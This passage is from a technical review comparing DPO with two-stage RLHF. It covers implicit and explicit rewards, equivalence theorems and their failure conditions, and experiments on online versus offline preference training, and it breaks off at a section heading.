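Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank answers correctly even if the model rarely produces a correct one. For a given margin $\delta$, there is a model whose implicit reward is at least $\delta$ higher for every correct answer than for every incorrect one, but whose total probability of answering correctly is at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ times the reference policy's. With a margin of 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor is 148. If the reference policy solves a problem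 once in 10 billion attempts, such a model may still solve it only about once in 67 million.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding such a route can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link. Each prompt described a network of 10 points. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected answer listed them in an order that did not. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on 200 more.

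| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, yet the model did not write a correct cycle for any network in the training or test set. This result doesn't rule out some improvement over random guessing, because the researchers sampled only one answer per prompt. If a network has only one cycle, a random ordering of its 10 points is correct about once in 181,000 tries, so a model ten times better than random guessing could still produce nothing correct in 1,200 attempts. But the model clearly did not learn to find cycles nearly as reliably as it recognized them.

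This is the clearest case of a model learning a reward from DPO's loss without learning the behavior the reward favors. A model that had learned by imitating the chosen answers would be able to write cycles, at least for the networks it trained on. The result is compatible with the theorem that every model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, because an answer that the reference policy almost never gives can stay rare even if it has the highest reward. Likelihood displacement can make it even rarer.

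The experiment rules out the model's need to generate answers as a general explanation for poor implicit rewards, but the task is artificial. Every answer is a list of the same 10 numbers, so the test has none of the unfamiliar wording that causes trouble in chat.

### Implicit rewards in 2026

Newer tests still favor explicit reward models for judging chat. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Zhou and Li generated four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each suited one of them. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project scored the right answer higher in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for a DPO model with the same 8-billion-parameter base. In picking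 the best of all four answers, where guessing gives 25%, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li evaluated picked the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

Much of the current interest in implicit rewards concerns reasoning and long conversations, because a log-ratio can be split into a score for each token without anyone labeling individual steps. These scores are often unreliable. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) assigns implicit rewards to whole turns instead, citing the poor generalization and high variance of token scores.

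*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* keeps the log-ratio but removes the mismatch between training on complete solutions and scoring unfinished ones. The mismatch matters because many ways of dividing a solution's total among its tokens fit the label equally well, so the score of an unfinished solution can be nearly arbitrary. The paper's alternative, prefix-value learning, trains the score at every point in the solution. After $t$ tokens, the score is the average log-ratio so far,

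$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $s_i$ is the prompt and the tokens before $y_i$. Training pushes this score above a fixed positive margin if the solution ends in a correct answer, and below the corresponding negative margin if it doesn't. A sound first step in a solution that later fails receives a negative label, but the same kind of step also appears in solutions that succeed. Over many samples, the score comes to reflect how often solutions that begin this way turn out to be correct.

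The table shows how well different reward models located errors in step-by-step solutions to math problems. The solutions were formatted differently from those in training. Scores are F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 100.

| Base model | DPO | Whole-solution labels | Prefix-value learning | Explicit (Q-RM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
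| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

An implicit reward trained with prefix-value learning did at least as well as an explicit one on all four base models. A better training target can therefore make up much of the difference on this task, and the formula for the implicit reward is not the main obstacle. The benefit was smaller when the reward models chose among complete solutions from the same model that had supplied the training data, where the DPO reward was already close to the others. On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 46.7% for the DPO reward, 46.8% for prefix-value learning and 47.3% for the explicit model.

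The better scores from prefix-value learning also helped in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 14.5% on five math benchmarks when trained with a program that checks final answers. Adding step-level rewards from a DPO model lowered the average to 14.0%, while adding those from prefix-value learning raised it to 16.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 33.5% to 34.3% with the DPO rewards and to 36.3% with the prefix-value rewards.

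## When DPO gives the same model as a reward model followed by reinforcement learning

An implicit and an explicit reward trained on the same pairs can rank new answers differently, but the derivation of DPO implies that, under ideal conditions, DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy. Several groups have since worked out those conditions and what happens when one fails. If the two methods produce different policies, DPO might be learning a reward badly or doing something other than learning a reward.

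### The equivalence theorems

Swamy and colleagues prove two versions of the equivalence. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the language model can represent, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that the explicit reward model can represent. The first version leaves out the reference policy. It assumes that $\mathcal{R}$ contains exactly the local rewards, $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for each $\pi$ in $\Pi$, and that every optimization is exact. Without a reference policy and with beta at 1, DPO fits

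$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward $\hat r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ with the same loss, then solves

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$ replaces the KL penalty. It is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. The theorem is that $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}=\hat\pi$.

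The first step of the proof relies on maximum likelihood giving the same model however we parameterize it. If a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses, we can estimate the probability of heads as 0.7 or the log-odds as 0.85, and both numbers describe the same coin. Similarly, DPO and reward-model training minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$.

Second, the reinforcement learning stage finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the distribution proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$. That distribution is $\hat\pi$, which is already in $\Pi$, so reinforcement learning returns $\hat\pi$. For example, if $\hat r$ gives three answers rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, exponentiating them gives the probabilities that $\hat\pi$ assigns to those answers, 60%, 30% and 10%.

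Swamy and colleagues describe both methods as projections, which find the member of a set closest to a given point. DPO projects the data directly onto the set of policies, using the forward KL divergence. RLHF first projects the data onto the set of rewards using the forward KL divergence, then projects the fitted reward onto the set of policies using the reverse KL divergence. Both methods give the same policy if the fitted reward corresponds exactly to a policy that the model can represent.

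The second version restores the reference policy, so the direct method is DPO with beta set to 1. This version also assumes realizability, meaning that $\Pi$ contains the policies that minimize the loss over all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy. This assumption is needed because the fitted reward is now the log-probability of one policy, while the RLHF optimum is that policy multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled. A limited model may be able to represent the first policy but not the second.

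This assumption is unnecessary if $\mathcal{R}$ contains the implicit rewards, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, instead of the log-probabilities. The first stage of RLHF then finds DPO's implicit reward, and the second returns the DPO policy, because every model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. This holds no matter how badly the model fits the data.

Neither theorem requires people to choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If they don't, both methods fit the same wrong model in the same way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader, each following a separate Bradley–Terry model.

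| Summary | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Reward, type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others because votes don't measure how strongly readers feel. With a uniform reference policy, beta set to 1 and all pairs judged equally often, DPO gives the medium summary a probability of 33.6% and the others 33.2% each. Maximizing average reward minus the KL penalty would give it only 26%. An explicit reward model fitted to the same votes has the same error, so two-stage RLHF ends with the same policy as DPO, and neither method learns what would satisfy people most.

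### When the models are too limited

In practice, the policy and the reward model often differ in what they can represent. An early RLHF system from OpenAI paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze this mismatch assuming unlimited Bradley–Terry data and exact optimization. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

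| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better; equal if the two classes match |

When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preference labels, which may be a different policy. In the opposite case, where only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO can still find the optimal policy because it never uses the reward model.

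Online DPO does not always solve the first problem. Shi and colleagues prove that PILAF, a method for choosing pairs, makes the online DPO loss approximate the RLHF objective when the implicit reward is already nearly correct. They also construct a case with a limited policy in which online DPO with PILAF does no better than ordinary DPO, and both do worse than RLHF. When the two model classes match but neither is adequate, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and RLHF.

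*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* explains what DPO does when the policy is too limited. Write $P_r$ for the preference that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from a reward $r$, $r^*$ for the true reward, and $n_{12}$ for the number of times labelers compare answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. For a single prompt, DPO's implicit reward is

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{12}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{r^*}(y_1\succ y_2)\,\|\,P_r(y_1\succ y_2)\big),$$

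where the search covers only the implicit rewards that the model can represent. If the true reward is among them, up to a constant for each prompt, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts act as weights in the compromise between pairs mentioned in the worked example.

The paper illustrates the problem using an example with three answers, A, B and C. To match the earlier worked example, let their rewards be 2, 1 and 0, with a uniform reference policy and beta at 1. The language model now has only one adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Making either A or B more likely therefore makes the other less likely.

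Suppose labelers compare every pair of answers often enough for a separate reward model to learn all three rewards, but one pair makes up most of the data. The paper's theorem covers large values of beta, while the table gives the exact optima when beta is 1.

| Method | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
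| RLHF | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A–B | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A–C | 87% | 2% | 12% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B–C | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 | 0.58 |

If nearly all comparisons are between B and C, and labelers prefer B to C 73% of the time, DPO matches this figure by setting $\theta$ to 1. This also lowers the probability of A, the best answer. The resulting policy is worse than the reference policy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. This can't happen to RLHF once it has learned the true reward, because it can always keep the reference policy without penalty.

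The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. To stop them from accounting for everything, AuxDPO requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

on average over prompts, where the gradient is that of the trainable policy at its starting point. A reward that satisfies this condition gives the policy no reason to move in any direction. In the example, the condition makes $\delta$ equal for A and B. The rewards (2, 1, 0) therefore split into (1.5, 1.5, 0), which $\delta$ absorbs, and (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the policy can represent.

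With beta at 1, AuxDPO gives A a probability of 51% whichever pair dominates. This is below RLHF's 66% because the condition is exact only for small changes to the policy. With beta at 10, both methods give A 35%.

For real models, AuxDPO enforces the condition approximately, with a penalty. One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This suggests that AuxDPO is useful, but doesn't show that misspecification caused DPO's weak result. The extra numbers also let training reduce the loss without changing the policy as much, and that alone may have improved accuracy.

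### When the data are limited

The first equivalence theorem holds for datasets of any size, but its proof assumes that each loss has a single minimum. Without that assumption, the theorem guarantees only that the two methods have the same set of optima. When each pair has one label, many policies can bring the loss close to zero, as with the unanimous labels in the worked example.

Some of these policies are useless because they give nearly all the probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues identified such degenerate optima, and their remedy is the loss mentioned earlier that takes its targets from an explicit reward model. For a pair of answers, it is

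$$\Big(\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

If this reaches zero on enough pairs to connect all the answers to a prompt, the implicit and explicit rewards differ only by a constant. The policy is then the RLHF optimum for that reward model, even though it was trained without reinforcement learning. It also inherits any errors in the explicit reward.

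With a single well-defined optimum, the methods can still need different amounts of data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyze a simple setting in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of an answer, and the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, apart from a normalizing constant. The policy's features must be able to express every reward that the reward features can. With $n$ comparisons, the shortfall in average reward from the best possible policy is roughly

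$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term for the effect of the KL penalty. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features, a million comparisons and beta at 0.1, the formulas give 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

With beta fixed, DPO's figure falls faster as data accumulate, but the omitted penalty term remains. Nika and colleagues therefore suggest setting beta to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes DPO's figure $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features. They also find that if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the reward features, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove, whereas lowering beta as the dataset grows can reduce DPO's additional error. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for limited reward models.

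A reward model can also learn the reward more accurately than DPO when both have equally many features. Shi and colleagues prove that if the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, DPO's estimation error from $n$ comparisons is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted by searching for the few relevant features can achieve $k\log d/n$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.1 and about 0.001. A method that is easier to compute has a weaker guarantee, of about 0.03. The reward model's advantage comes from using the fact that few features matter, which DPO's formula for the reward can obscure. Neither analysis applies directly to language models, which learn their own features during training.

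Swamy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why RLHF might do better with neural networks. In a maze, seeing that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall may be enough to learn a reward, but learning the policy directly requires data that show which way to turn at every point. They prove that if the reward model considers only a set of simple rewards, two-stage RLHF gives the same result as searching directly over the policies that are optimal for those rewards, as long as the models can represent the solutions. Ordinary DPO searches all policies, and there is no obvious way to restrict it to those policies without first fitting a reward.

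This explanation holds only if neural networks learn simple rewards from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could represent both. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that they do, but do not prove it for language models. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, since there would then be enough comparisons to determine the policy everywhere.

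### Must the RLHF optimum favor the chosen answer?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the derivation of DPO depends on an assumption that others had overlooked. In their view, the two methods have the same objective if and only if the optimal RLHF policy gives every chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In terms of the reference policy, the condition is

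$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_c)-r^*(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

The following pair violates this. Suppose the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are −3 under the reference policy, the reward gap is 1 and beta is 1. RLHF adds the reward gap divided by beta to the reference log-odds, which gives −2 at its optimum. The optimal policy therefore still gives the rejected answer about seven times as often as the chosen one.

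A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of labels favor the better answer and 27% favor the other. If the policy's log-odds are $\delta$, the expected DPO loss is

$$-0.73\log\sigma(\delta+3)-0.27\log\sigma(-\delta-3).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\delta+3)$ equals 0.73, so $\delta$ is −2, the same as for RLHF. The table compares this loss with the loss when every label favors the better answer.

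| Log-odds of the better answer | Loss with Bradley–Terry labels | Loss with unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (reference policy) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −2 (RLHF optimum) | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.02 |

With Bradley–Terry labels, DPO does not raise the better answer's probability above the rejected one's. A policy that gives both answers equal probability would have a higher loss than the reference policy. The equivalence therefore holds even when the supposed condition is violated.

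The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, make the chosen answer slightly more likely, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels that favor the chosen answer. When the opposite labels are included in their Bradley–Terry proportions, the two effects cancel at the RLHF optimum, so the loss does not fall. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the condition holds, because the reference policy's log-odds drop out. If it were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF differ for every reference policy, including those for which they agree according to the other half of the theorem.

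The proofs begin with a concession that the substitution behind DPO works regardless of which answer the RLHF optimum favors. According to the same note, the objectives still differ because the DPO loss always pushes the chosen answer's log-odds upward without limit. That is true when the labels are unanimous, as the last column of the table shows, but Azar and colleagues had already identified this problem, and it also arises with good reference policies.

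Under the objective that both methods share, a policy can improve on a reference policy that strongly favors a bad answer and still favor that answer. Yang and colleagues call such policies undesirable, but the RLHF optimum in the example is one of them. They acknowledge that RLHF can produce such a policy and regard it as the optimal compromise between the reward and the KL penalty. Making the better answer more likely than the bad one requires a smaller beta, a better reference policy or a different objective.

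Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with beta at 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of bad preferences. The reference policy's log-odds have a standard deviation of about 47, partly because longer answers have much lower probabilities. The average correction from the reward is only 0.2. If the log-odds are spread roughly evenly around zero, nearly half the pairs will violate the condition regardless of answer quality. An average correction of 0.2 also implies a reward gap of 0.02, which would mean labelers agree on the better answer only about 50.5% of the time. The rewards are therefore probably not on the scale that the Bradley–Terry model requires.

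Constrained preference optimization (CPO) adds a margin to the DPO loss, so the chosen answer has to gain more before the loss becomes small. In one experiment, the reference policy was deliberately worsened by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% of the dataset, and the rest of the dataset was used for training. CPO achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.2% for DPO. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. The experiment did not include RLHF with the same reference policy, so it isn't evidence that DPO and RLHF differ.

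### Inequivalence is not evidence of imitation

When the conditions for equivalence fail, DPO still fits a reward to comparisons, even if it fits badly, and does not switch to copying the chosen answers. In the example with one adjustable number, it matched the labelers' preference for B over C exactly but wrongly assigned a low reward to A.

Equivalence doesn't rule out imitation either. The theorems hold for any labels, so when DPO copies an expert exactly, two-stage RLHF does too under ideal conditions.

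## How the classification affects experiments that compare algorithms

DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same policy under ideal conditions, but RLHF has done better in most published comparisons. If DPO is imitation, these results suggest that reinforcement learning works better than imitation. If DPO learns a reward, something else must explain the gap, because both methods fit a reward to the same pairs. We need to know what else differed between the training runs to choose between these explanations.

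### What separates DPO from PPO

Replacing DPO with PPO adds a separate reward model, changes whose answers the model trains on, and changes the loss. The table lists both methods and three others. In best-of-n fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and supervised fine-tuning makes that answer more likely.

| Method | Separate reward model | Answers used in training | Loss for the policy | Worse answers |
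|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | None | Fixed dataset | Likelihood of the answer | Ignored |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | Picks the best answer | The model's own samples | Likelihood of the answer | Discarded |
| DPO | None | Fixed dataset | Pairwise | Pushed down |
| Online DPO | Usually picks the winner | The model's own samples | Pairwise | Pushed down |
| PPO | Scores every answer | The model's own samples | Policy gradient | Pushed down if they score below expectation |

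Behavior cloning and PPO differ in every column, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the result. Online DPO allows narrower comparisons because it has the same loss as DPO and differs from PPO mainly in the loss. Some methods don't match any row exactly. For example, the DPO run in *OffSeeker* used the model's own attempts, but collected them all before training to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning.

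*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, attributes the main weakness of offline preference training to its data rather than its loss. Training can correct only the mistakes that appear in the collected comparisons, and the model may make mistakes that don't appear there. Online training removes this limit but requires more computation, because the model has to generate several answers to each prompt and a reward model has to score them. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the total computation to about a third, with no loss of performance, by choosing useful prompts before generating any answers.

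### The comparisons of 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, divided the field into "reward-based" methods such as PPO and "reward-free" methods such as DPO. They wanted to know why DPO led academic benchmarks when the most successful chatbots relied on PPO. After careful tuning, PPO beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. Their best-known figure compares PPO with the earlier system AlphaCode rather than with DPO. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of a set of contest problems, while AlphaCode solved 16.4%.

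These experiments changed the reward model, the source of the answers and the loss at the same time. One of the improvements to PPO also changed the objective by letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy instead of keeping it frozen. The results therefore show that a well-tuned PPO system can beat DPO, but not that the reward model is the reason.

Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy two-stage RLHF can produce minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimize it. In their example, the reference policy gives two answers 50% each and a third answer 0%, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO can end with 10% on the first answer and 90% on the third, because its loss does not include answers outside the data. RLHF cannot, because an answer with a reference probability of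 zero stays at zero.

This argument requires the reference policy to give the third answer a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. Suppose the probability is one in a million and beta is 0.1. If an explicit reward model scores the third answer 1.5 points above the first, the RLHF optimum also favors the third, by more than six to one. So RLHF is safe only if its reward model doesn't overrate unseen answers, or if training stops before the policy generates them.

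In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight possible answers, PPO's advantage over DPO came from on-policy sampling and not from a better reward. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 11% to 23%. The explicit reward model also overrated unseen answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which the team attributes to the KL penalty on the answers the policy generates.

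Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the answers' source by using the IPO loss throughout. For offline training, they took pairs of answers from a fixed dataset. For online training, they sampled pairs from the current policy and labeled the winners with a preference model fitted to that same dataset. They then used a separate "golden" preference model, as a proxy for human judgment, to compare the trained models' answers with those of a fixed baseline.

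On four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same KL divergence from that point, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarization and helpfulness. If anything, the setup favored offline training, because its results were pooled from many hyperparameter settings, while online training used only one.

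Two follow-up tests by Tang and colleagues bear on the labels. They note that if we read offline methods as a contrastive version of supervised fine-tuning, better answers in the dataset should close the gap with online methods, and if we read them as training a reward model, more accurate ranking should close it. But answer quality did not convincingly explain the gap, and the offline policies ranked pairs more accurately than the online ones while writing worse answers. Building the offline dataset from answers close to those of the starting model did help. Larger policies and a loss without pairwise comparisons did not close the gap.

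That same year, Ivison and colleagues separated the effects of data, training procedure and loss for DPO and PPO. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues, also that year, argued that online methods do better when the answers a reward model scores highest lie outside the preference data.

### The same loss with different data

Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why online training outperforms offline training when their equivalence theorems predict equal performance. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as DPO and was trained on the same human preferences. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries were used as a preference pair. The table shows how often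 GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

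Online DPO from the fine-tuned model took as many gradient steps as one pass of DPO and outperformed it by about six points at both sizes. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues reported a gap of 10 to 12 points, which stayed roughly constant as they reduced the preference data.

This is strong evidence that the DPO loss is not what limits DPO's performance. It also rules out an explanation based on reward margins. Razin, Lin and colleagues found that explicit reward models separate answers by wider margins than implicit ones, and earlier work had linked wider margins to faster reinforcement learning. But margins cannot affect online DPO, because it uses only the ranking of the answers.

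Only the data changed, but it changed in three ways. The answers came from the model being trained rather than various older models, they were judged by a reward model rather than by people, and each pair consisted of the best and worst of 25 summaries.

### Six explanations for the gap

The result is puzzling because the reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, so sampling more summaries and scoring them with this model adds no new information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations.

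The first possibility is that feedback on the model's own samples is valuable in itself, as Tang and colleagues had concluded. The theoretical objection is that the labels are only the reward model's predictions, and with unlimited computation one could derive the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling. This makes the benefit harder to explain but doesn't show that there is none.

Another explanation is that offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference policy, because the loss constrains the policy only on answers that the data cover. Swamy and colleagues reply that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap but does not close it, and that SimPO, a variant with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. They also note that their offline and online runs used the same regularizer. This last reply is weak because the hypothesis is that the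 same regularizer works less well on answers from other models.

Extra samples may make optimization easier even if they are redundant. To test this, the team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Adding more redundant samples therefore helps little, although the first batch may still have made optimization easier.

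Explicit reward models might also make better use of varied data. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. DPO on this dataset reached 56.8%, online DPO from the fine-tuned model 58.8%, and online DPO from the DPO model 65.2%. If the hypothesis were right, the gap between DPO and online DPO should have shrunk on the narrower data, but it did not.

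In the same experiment, offline DPO on the fine-tuned model's own summaries did as well without a reward model as online DPO had done in the main experiment (56.8% against 56.1%). Part of the original gap may therefore come from whose answers are in the data. However, GPT-4o both labeled these pairs and judged the final summaries, which probably helped too.

The fifth explanation is that explicit reward models generalize better to new answers, and the evidence supported it. On held-out pairs, the smaller explicit reward model gave the labelers' choices a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for an implicit reward trained without a reference policy and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. The ranking was the same for the larger models, and it matched how well each reward picked the best of up to 25 summaries. Swamy and colleagues accept this finding but consider it incomplete, because it doesn't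 explain why the explicit reward would be more accurate even on familiar data.

### Simple verifiers and complicated policies

The paper's own explanation, which the earlier maze example illustrates, is that two-stage RLHF considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This explanation applies when checking an answer is easier than producing one, a condition called a generation–verification gap.

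DPO fits a reward too, so it might seem to have the same advantage. Swamy and colleagues answer that its reward is really a Q-function, and a Q-function can be much more complicated than the reward it comes from. Leaving out the reference policy and setting beta to 1, the Q-value of writing token $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$Q^*(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\,\text{starting with}\,s,a}\exp\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

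A reward that only checks whether a summary mentions the main point is simple, but the Q-value of the summary's first word depends on a sum over every possible way of finishing the summary. Converting Q-values into a policy takes one line of arithmetic, so learning them is about as hard as learning the policy directly. On this view, DPO does learn a reward, but it learns it as Q-values, which lack the simplicity that makes rewards easy to learn.

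Three experiments support the explanation. When choosing among several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better, but making the policy larger did help. This suggests that judging these summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

The other two experiments removed the supposed gap, and online DPO lost its advantage in both. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which made them barely harder to write than to judge. DPO had a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one that the model has no access to. A simple function can't compute this reward because the calculation requires the hidden text. DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a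 second pass of ordinary DPO 0.358.

The explanation correctly predicted both results, but so did some of its rivals. There are few plausible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset can cover most of them, and the coverage hypothesis also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, a learned reward model has to score text that wasn't in its training data. If it scores that text badly, every hypothesis predicts that online training will fail. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against their own explanation.

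### Does the Hamiltonian-cycle result contradict this?

Razin, Lin and colleagues showed with Hamiltonian cycles that an implicit reward can be used to identify correct answers that the model cannot write. This conflicts with part of the account by Swamy and colleagues, who say that an implicit reward ranks answers less accurately because fitting it means learning something equivalent to a generator. Razin, Lin and colleagues instead attribute the poorer ranking to reliance on particular tokens.

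The two papers are compatible on why online training produces better policies. The claim that two-stage RLHF searches a smaller set of policies is about the quality of what the model writes, so it is consistent with a DPO model that can recognize Hamiltonian cycles but not write them. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether a separate reward model would have led to a better generator. Reinforcement learning would also have had few successes to reinforce, because the starting model almost never writes a valid cycle.

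Still, the work on tokens weakens the case for the simple-verifier explanation. Swamy and colleagues say their hypothesis predicts that explicit rewards rank answers better than implicit ones. If sensitivity to wording causes that difference, online DPO may benefit simply because the explicit reward model labels the policy's new answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward would. To separate the two explanations, one could improve the implicit reward's ranking without making it simpler, then use it to label the online pairs.

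### Cloning, offline reinforcement learning and DPO on the same records

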